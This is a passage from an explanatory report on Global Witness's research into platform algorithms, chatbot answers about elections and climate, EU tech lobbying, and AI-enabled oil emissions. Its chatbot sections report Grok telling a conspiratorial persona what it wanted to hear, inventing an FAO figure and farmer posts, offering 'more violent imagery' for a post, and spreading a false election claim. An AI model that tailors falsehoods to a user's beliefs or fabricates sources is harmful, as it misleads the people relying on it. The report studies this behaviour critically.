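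The volume of posts alone probably doesn't explain all of the skew Global Witness found. As a rough calculation, if AfD supporters posted three times as many videos as supporters of each of the other three parties, a feed that chose among these videos at random would be 50% pro-AfD. To reach 78%, the algorithm would have to be about three and a half times as likely to pick any given pro-AfD video as a rival's. The real figure could be higher or lower, because many people who use #afd are attacking the party.

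Engagement could account for much of the rest. Polaris Research's *Love, Loathing, and Loyalty*, a study of more than 20,000 German TikTok videos, found that the SPD posted the most while the AfD dominated engagement, with 171 million plays. But plays can't cleanly explain what TikTok recommends, because they partly result from its recommendations. The SPD's results in the Potsdam data also fit this explanation poorly, since the party appeared relatively rarely in the feeds despite many views, likes and comments. Jensen and colleagues suggest that tone may matter, since the three parties that gained most were also especially negative and critical in their posts.

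Some of the engagement on X came from abroad. AlgorithmWatch's *The Musk Effect* found that the most engaged-with posts in its data were Alice Weidel's posts about Musk's support for the AfD, which she leads, and that they seemed to spread largely among English-speaking audiences. So an algorithm that rewards engagement could promote a post to German voters because people who cannot vote in Germany liked it.

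Global Witness says that right-wing posts tend to attract more engagement because they are often provocative, so it and TikTok disagree less than their public exchange suggests. TikTok denies that it favours any party, and these studies don't show that anyone there chose to. As with the job adverts, software that predicts what people will respond to can produce lopsided results without anyone intending them. TikTok could still change those results. In 2019, YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce what it called borderline content, and reported that Americans' watch time for such videos from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70% on average.

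### Grok and the elections of 2024

Chatbots pose a different problem for researchers because the wording of a user's question can change the answer. Global Witness began its chatbot tests with elections. Before Britain's general election of July 2024, it found political bias in the tweets that Grok suggested, according to its *New investigation reveals political bias on X’s AI chatbot*.

In a survey of 2,499 British adults around the time of that election, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information. Few of them can have used Grok, which was then available only to paying X subscribers. Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen tested three other chatbots in the two weeks before the vote for *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (2024), collecting 300 answers to 100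 questions. ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity generally answered, while Google's Gemini often declined to.

Separately, American election officials got X to act on Grok's best-known election error of that summer. After Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July, Grok falsely told users that Kamala Harris had missed the ballot deadline in nine states, according to AI Incident Database's *American electorate*. The secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Musk to complain. They said the claim had reached millions of people through other platforms and that Grok had repeated it for ten days before it was corrected.

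X then made Grok display a link to Vote.gov, an official site, before answering questions about the election. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot*, noted that the change did not seem to affect Grok's ability to make misleading images of candidates. A link would also do little about political bias, which is harder to correct than a wrong date because people disagree about which answers are neutral.

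### Oil companies and chatbots in 2024

In 2024, Global Witness's Climate Disinformation Unit asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI about climate and fossil fuel companies. None of them denied climate change, but Global Witness reported a problem with greenwashing, in which a polluter advertises its small green projects to distract from its main business. Ava Lee wrote in Development and Cooperation (D+C) that the chatbots often quoted from oil companies' own websites and press releases, which made corporate messages look neutral. Meta AI described TotalEnergies' "commitment to sustainability" as "evident". Grok's answers in a setting called "fun mode" were much ruder, and compared Shell's presence at climate conferences to inviting Dracula to a blood drive.

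The chatbots' use of press releases is a weakness, because a reader may not realise that a chatbot is repeating a company's description of itself. Global Witness also concluded that some chatbots did not adequately reflect the companies' complicity in the climate crisis. That is harder to check than a finding that a chatbot said something false, because how much criticism is adequate is partly a political judgement.

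### The persona test of 2025

In November 2025, during the COP30 climate conference, Global Witness tested whether chatbots adapt their climate answers to information about the user. It put the same questions to ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI as two invented personas, named in The Nerve as April Peters and Harry Smith. One liked scientists, had supported lockdown and preferred mainstream media. The other disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 was not real and vaccines were dangerous, and preferred online influencers. Neither persona mentioned climate change, so any difference in the answers would show that the chatbot was drawing inferences from the user's other beliefs.

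The researchers used new accounts and a clean browser, and asked seven questions in a fixed order. These included whether to worry more about climate or the economy, whom to trust on climate, and whether oil companies should attend COP30. Two were requests for social media posts that would get a lot of engagement. When a chatbot offered further help, the researchers sometimes accepted with a neutral reply such as "yes".

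Grok's answers differed the most between users. It gave the conventional user reasonable information and recommended climate scientists and journalists. It told the conspiratorial user that the climate crisis was uncertain, questioned whether climate data had been manipulated, and recommended "climate truth-tellers" whom the website DeSmog lists as spreading misinformation. One of its draft posts called people at the conference "globalist parasites", and Grok offered to add "more violent imagery".

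ChatGPT also adapted its answers to the user, but less strongly. It named some climate sceptics to the conspiratorial user, but also stated the scientific consensus and warned that other scientists dispute many of the sceptics' claims. Meta AI gave both users similar information and recommended similar people. Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) says that OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to requests for comment, and does not mention asking Meta.

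Global Witness describes no repeat conversations, which weakens the test because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. To measure the effect of the persona, researchers would need to run each one many times and check that the answers differ more between personas than between runs of the same persona. Chance is unlikely to explain Grok's shift, which was large and consistent across subjects, but it could more easily explain ChatGPT's smaller one.

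The wording of the prompts also pushed the chatbots towards naming influencers. The conspiratorial user's introduction said he preferred "online influencers who I can trust to tell me the truth", and a later question asked for people "who I can trust to tell me the truth about climate". A chatbot that named influencers was therefore partly doing what he had asked. This excuses choosing influencers over institutions, but not choosing influencers who are wrong about climate science. ChatGPT's warnings show that a chatbot could take his preference into account without endorsing such influencers.

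Some of Grok's answers would be failures for any user. It cited a projection by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization of a 15% calorie shortfall by 2030 under net zero policies, which Global Witness could not find. It also presented "real farmer stories" from posts that appear not to exist. Other examples on Global Witness's list are much weaker. Global Witness objected when Grok suggested a post calling for more carbon capture funding, arguing that disinformation campaigns promote the technology, but many mainstream climate plans also include it.

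Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* also describes the change in Grok that Global Witness noticed. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told the magazine that models like Grok are "really quite malleable", and that their makers can push them towards a particular viewpoint.

That malleability also limits how long these results stay true. Global Witness found in 2024 that no major chatbot denied climate change, but a year later Grok did, at least with a user who seemed receptive. Meta AI gave the clearest examples of greenwashing in 2024 but was the steadiest of the three chatbots in 2025, though the questions were different. OpenAI has since replaced its models, so the persona test doesn't show how ChatGPT would answer Harry Smith today. The method is cheap enough to repeat with every new release.

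## What has Global Witness done about tech lobbying and regulation?

Global Witness did most of its work on tech lobbying in 2021 and 2022, while the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act (DSA). It tracked the industry's meetings with senior officials and published a study with Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors corporate influence. It also campaigned with others for a law that would open platforms to outside scrutiny, and got part of what it wanted. It has played a small part in the later fight over the AI Act.

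### How outsiders trace lobbying in Brussels

Anyone tracing a company's lobbying usually starts with the EU's transparency register, where organisations declare what they spend on influencing the institutions. Lobbyists must register to get an access badge. Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* (2024) counted almost 13,000 organisations in the register, with declared spending of between €1.6 billion and €2.4 billion a year. Senior Commission officials have also disclosed their meetings with lobbyists since November 2014, and had listed more than 30,000 by 2024. To learn what people said at a meeting, researchers have to request the emails and minutes under freedom of information rules.

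These records leave out money spent on swaying public opinion, which can exceed the lobbying budget a company declares. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024), a study of the DSA negotiations, found that Amazon spent more than €8 million on a print campaign in German newspapers in 2021, over twice its spending on direct lobbying in Brussels that year. The list of meetings was also narrower until April 2025, when Transparency International EU added meetings with management-level Commission staff to its public database, according to *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025).

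Document requests reveal the most, but the answers often come too late to matter. In early 2022, the campaign group LobbyControl asked the European Parliament for the working papers from its negotiations on the Digital Markets Act, the DSA's companion law on competition. Parliament sent a link the next day and said it had nothing else, but leaked papers showed that it did. LobbyControl appealed in February and got its answer on 27 April, four weeks after the negotiators reached a deal, according to its *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2023). Silva (2022) made the same complaint about the DSA, whose final negotiations were also held in private.

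Global Witness joined more than 40 NGOs and trade unions in an open letter against this secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Over 40 NGOs and trade unions demand transparency* (2022) notes that the EU's General Court had ruled in 2018 that the public's right of access covers such papers. The delay favoured companies with good contacts, which, unlike most citizens' groups, could respond to leaked drafts while the text was still open to change.

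### EU Tech Watch

In 2021, Global Witness launched EU Tech Watch, a Twitter bot that tweeted each time a senior European Commission official was due to meet a Big Tech lobbyist. After each meeting, Global Witness asked the Commission for documents on what was discussed. It has made about 75 such requests to EU bodies since 2018. One was about a meeting between Commissioner Didier Reynders and Microsoft on 7 July 2022, and the reply is dated 14 October.

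At the launch, Global Witness estimated that Big Tech had spent around €150 million on EU lobbying since 2010 and held around 1,000 meetings with senior Commission officials since November 2014. It took the spending figure from LobbyFacts, a database run by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Both figures cover Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft and the largest trade associations that lobby for them. They exclude the think tanks, law firms, consultancies and academics that these companies also fund, so Global Witness called its count conservative.

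The €150 million, which averages less than €14 million a year over eleven years, is easy to confuse with the €97 million a year that Global Witness gave at the same time. The second figure comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl and covers the whole digital industry, including hundreds of companies and associations.

A thousand meetings is an average of about 2.8 a week. The rate fell from about three a week before the pandemic to a little over two a week from January 2020, although Global Witness said Covid did not seem to have reduced the lobbying much, since almost 200 of the meetings had taken place in that later period. Five companies and their associations still accounted for at least 3% of all the meetings that senior officials disclosed, even though the city has thousands of registered lobby groups.

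It is unclear from the count whether the meetings changed anything. Officials drafting a law about five companies have good reason to meet them. Global Witness accepted that the companies' views should be heard, but objected to the imbalance between their access and everyone else's.

### The 2022 study and the complaints that followed

The April 2022 study by Global Witness and Corporate Europe Observatory came closer to showing what lobbyists wanted, because it drew on documents the lobbyists had sent to governments. Lomas (2022), in *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints*, reported that during the closed final negotiations, companies had proposed wording for amendments to weaken rules on matters such as tracking-based advertising.

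One part of it, published as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech tried to stop data access for NGOs and public scrutiny* (2022), is directly relevant to Global Witness's own tests. The Commission had proposed that the largest platforms give data only to vetted academic researchers, while Parliament wanted to include non-profit organisations. Google told the Swedish government that Parliament's proposal moved "in a dangerous direction" because the category was so broad that it put users' privacy at risk. Google also wanted to be able to block particular researchers. Spotify welcomed wording that protected trade secrets.

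Google lost the argument over non-profits, as the final law lets vetted civil society organisations apply for data. But the law also lets companies refuse requests by invoking trade secrets, an exemption that campaigners had tried to remove. Lobbying may not fully explain why the exemption survived, since Finland, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland had also seemed uneasy about deleting it. Gorwa and colleagues warn that watchdog groups tend to write more about companies getting their way than about lawmakers rebuffing them, and the dispute over data access included both.

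In October 2022, three social-democrat members of the European Parliament, Paul Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, filed nine complaints with the body that runs the transparency register. They accused Google, Meta and Amazon of lobbying through groups that claimed to speak for small businesses. According to Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*, they also named five lobby groups: CCIA, IAB Europe, SME Connect, Allied for Startups and the Connected Commerce Council. They asked for all eight organisations to lose access to EU institutions if the complaints were upheld.

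Tang argued that companies in the register promise to follow its code of conduct, which forbids obstructing the register, and that a company breaks this rule when it has someone else lobby for it without disclosing the link. Allied for Startups had Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as corporate funders when it campaigned on the DSA, and SME Connect received money from Amazon, Google and Meta, among others. But funding alone does not prove that the companies dictated a group's position, and a start-up that relies on cheap targeted adverts may sincerely oppose limits on them.

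Google and Amazon denied breaking the rules. Google said it had openly declared its partnership with the Connected Commerce Council. Amazon said it did not work with the council in Europe, though it did in the United States. Meta had not replied when Lomas published, and all five lobby groups denied wrongdoing. The council said the register had already questioned it in March 2022 and closed the case in June without a sanction. According to its register entry, it had stopped lobbying on EU policy as of May, shortly after negotiators agreed the DSA.

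That earlier case shows how little the register can do. If what an entry states is accurate, the case closes, even if the entry lists no members and lawmakers cannot tell who is paying. The complaints came six months after the Global Witness study and covered similar ground, but the MEPs had also been lobbied themselves and knew about it firsthand.

### What it wanted from the DSA

During the final negotiations on the Digital Services Act, Global Witness and eleven other organisations sent EU negotiators a joint briefing, People vs Big Tech's *Priorities for the Digital Services Act Trilogues*, calling for long-term accountability and outside scrutiny of platforms. Global Witness published its assessment of the act in *Brussels takes on Big Tech* on the day of Parliament's final vote in July 2022.

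Global Witness welcomed the law's requirements that platforms with at least 45 million users assess their risks and undergo a yearly independent audit. It also welcomed the decision to have the Commission supervise these platforms. Under the EU's data protection law, most supervision had fallen to Ireland, where many of the companies have their European headquarters, and Global Witness thought this arrangement had failed. It valued data access partly because it would allow larger feed tests.

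Global Witness got weaker advertising rules than it had asked for in the EU's Digital Services Act. The act bans platforms from targeting adverts with sensitive data, such as a user's health, religion or political beliefs, but the ban does not cover the display adverts that Google places on news websites. The group also thought last-minute exemptions had made the rule against manipulative design redundant. The last round of talks lasted nearly 16 hours, until two in the morning, and the public waited another 53 days to see the text.

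### Complaints and enforcement

Of Global Witness's complaints under the DSA, the one about LinkedIn had the clearest result. In February 2024, Global Witness and three digital rights organisations told the Commission that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the groups they had joined, which could reveal their politics, religion or health. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information in March. In June, LinkedIn withdrew the option in Europe without admitting a breach, and the Commission acknowledged that the complaint had prompted its request.

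The larger cases are harder to credit to Global Witness. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks in December 2024, after Romania annulled its presidential vote. The Commission relied on declassified Romanian intelligence and reports by unnamed third parties. Global Witness tested Romanian feeds the following spring, before the rerun, so that test cannot have prompted the case, though it may have added to the evidence.

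The Commission's case against X began in December 2023, before Global Witness had tested either Grok or X's feed around the German election. Two years later, the Commission fined X €120 million for its misleading blue ticks, its inadequate advert library and its obstruction of researchers seeking data. Global Witness had campaigned for the data access rule but did not supply the evidence that X had broken it. In January 2026, the Commission opened a further investigation into Grok over sexualised images of real people, which is unrelated to what Grok told Global Witness's invented users about the climate.

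American politicians, including Vice President JD Vance, called the fine on X an attack on free speech. The Commission replied that it had punished X for a lack of transparency and had not ordered it to remove any opinion. The reply is a convincing defence of that particular fine, since requiring a library of adverts does not stop anyone from expressing an opinion.

It works less well for the duty to reduce risks, which, as Global Witness noted, extends to content that is harmful but legal. A platform that faces a large fine for doing too little, and none for removing too much, has a reason to suppress lawful posts. Independent audits and data access offer some protection, because they let outsiders see what a platform has suppressed as well as promoted. The objection therefore has more force against some of Global Witness's demands, such as asking TikTok to show fewer far-right videos, which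 might restrict speech, than against others, such as asking it to explain how it ranks election videos.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The best-known research on AI lobbying in Brussels comes from groups other than Global Witness. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) found that 86% of the meetings senior Commission officials held on AI that year were with industry. It regarded one concession as a victory for the companies because they may assess for themselves whether an AI system counts as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the tech industry's lobbying budget at €151 million a year in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021, and counted 890 full-time lobbyists, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

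In January 2026, the same two groups published an analysis of the Digital Omnibus that compared the Commission's proposals, article by article, with the requests of technology companies and their associations. It concluded that Big Tech had shaped the retreat from regulation, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026). The Commission had presented the package as a simplification that would cut costs for business while keeping Europe's standards of protection. Apple, TikTok, IAB Europe and others have rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's wider claims about their lobbying, while Google and Meta did not respond, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

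A close match between a proposal and a lobbyist's request suggests lobbying influence, but the Commission could have reached the same view on its own. A draft that changed after a meeting would be stronger evidence, but delays in releasing documents make such evidence very hard to obtain in time.

EU institutions agreed the AI part of the package on 7 May 2026. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European non-profit law centre ECNL, says negotiators rejected some of the most dangerous changes but still weakened protections. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), nine organisations then urged lawmakers to vote the deal down. Global Witness was not one of them. It has contributed to the debate on AI rules mainly through its chatbot tests, which show behaviour a regulator might want to examine but don't address the Omnibus.

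### AI's climate cost

Campaign against Climate Change's *AI and datacentres* (2026) credits Global Witness with finding that two Microsoft contracts, with Exxon and Chevron, enabled 57.3 million tons of carbon emissions, more than three times what Microsoft emitted in 2023. The argument is that oil companies use Microsoft's cloud computing and AI to extract more oil, and that burning the extra oil does far more damage than running the data centres.

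The calculation appears to come from Will and Holly Alpine, two former Microsoft employees who now run a campaign called Enabled Emissions. In a letter to the Financial Times, which REDD-Monitor, in *Microsoft won’t save the planet*, quotes, they named Global Witness, Greenpeace and the Green Web Foundation as organisations that had also tried to measure the effect of such contracts. But they described the estimate for Exxon and Chevron as their own. Brapodd's *Burning Earth how AI helps Big Oil drill more*, the description of a podcast episode, gives their breakdown:

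| Contract | Extra oil per day | CO₂ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon | 50,000 barrels | 6.4 million tonnes |
| Chevron | 400,000 barrels | 51 million tonnes |

The total is 57.4 million tonnes, and the small gap is probably due to rounding. Nextjournal's *What's the carbon footprint of that oil and gas AI contract?* gives Exxon's unrounded figure as 6,356,475 tonnes a year, or about 0.35 tonnes a barrel. Applying that rate to all 450,000 barrels a day for a year gives 57.2 million tonnes. Stand.earth's *Microsoft’s Application of AI to Accelerate Oil & Gas Expansion* has a slightly higher figure for the Exxon contract, 6.8 million tonnes.

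The arithmetic holds up, but the assumptions are generous. Microsoft said in 2019 that its work could expand Exxon's production by "as much as" 50,000 barrels a day, according to Drilled, a climate news outlet. The estimate uses that maximum as the actual increase. It also assumes that every extra barrel adds to the oil the world burns, when some would replace oil from elsewhere. If half did, the increase in emissions would be roughly half as large. Chevron accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total, so an error in its production figure would change the estimate most. The 57.3 million tonnes is best read as an upper estimate by the Alpines, not as a finding by Global Witness.

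Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in 2019 that working with oil companies would help the companies move to clean energy. The Alpines replied in a 2021 memo that none of the 50 or so oil and gas companies Microsoft worked with claimed to be using its technology for that purpose.

A peer-reviewed study of August 2026 by the Alpines, independent researcher Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev of Purdue University makes the broader case with better methods. It suggests that by boosting fossil fuel production, AI will raise global emissions by nearly 5%, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. Unlike the estimate for the two contracts, it also weighs the extra oil and gas against the renewable energy that AI could help produce, and still finds a net increase in emissions under a range of scenarios, as Axios'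 *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reported. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, says the enabled emissions alone exceed those of today's data centres by 3.3 to 13.3 times.
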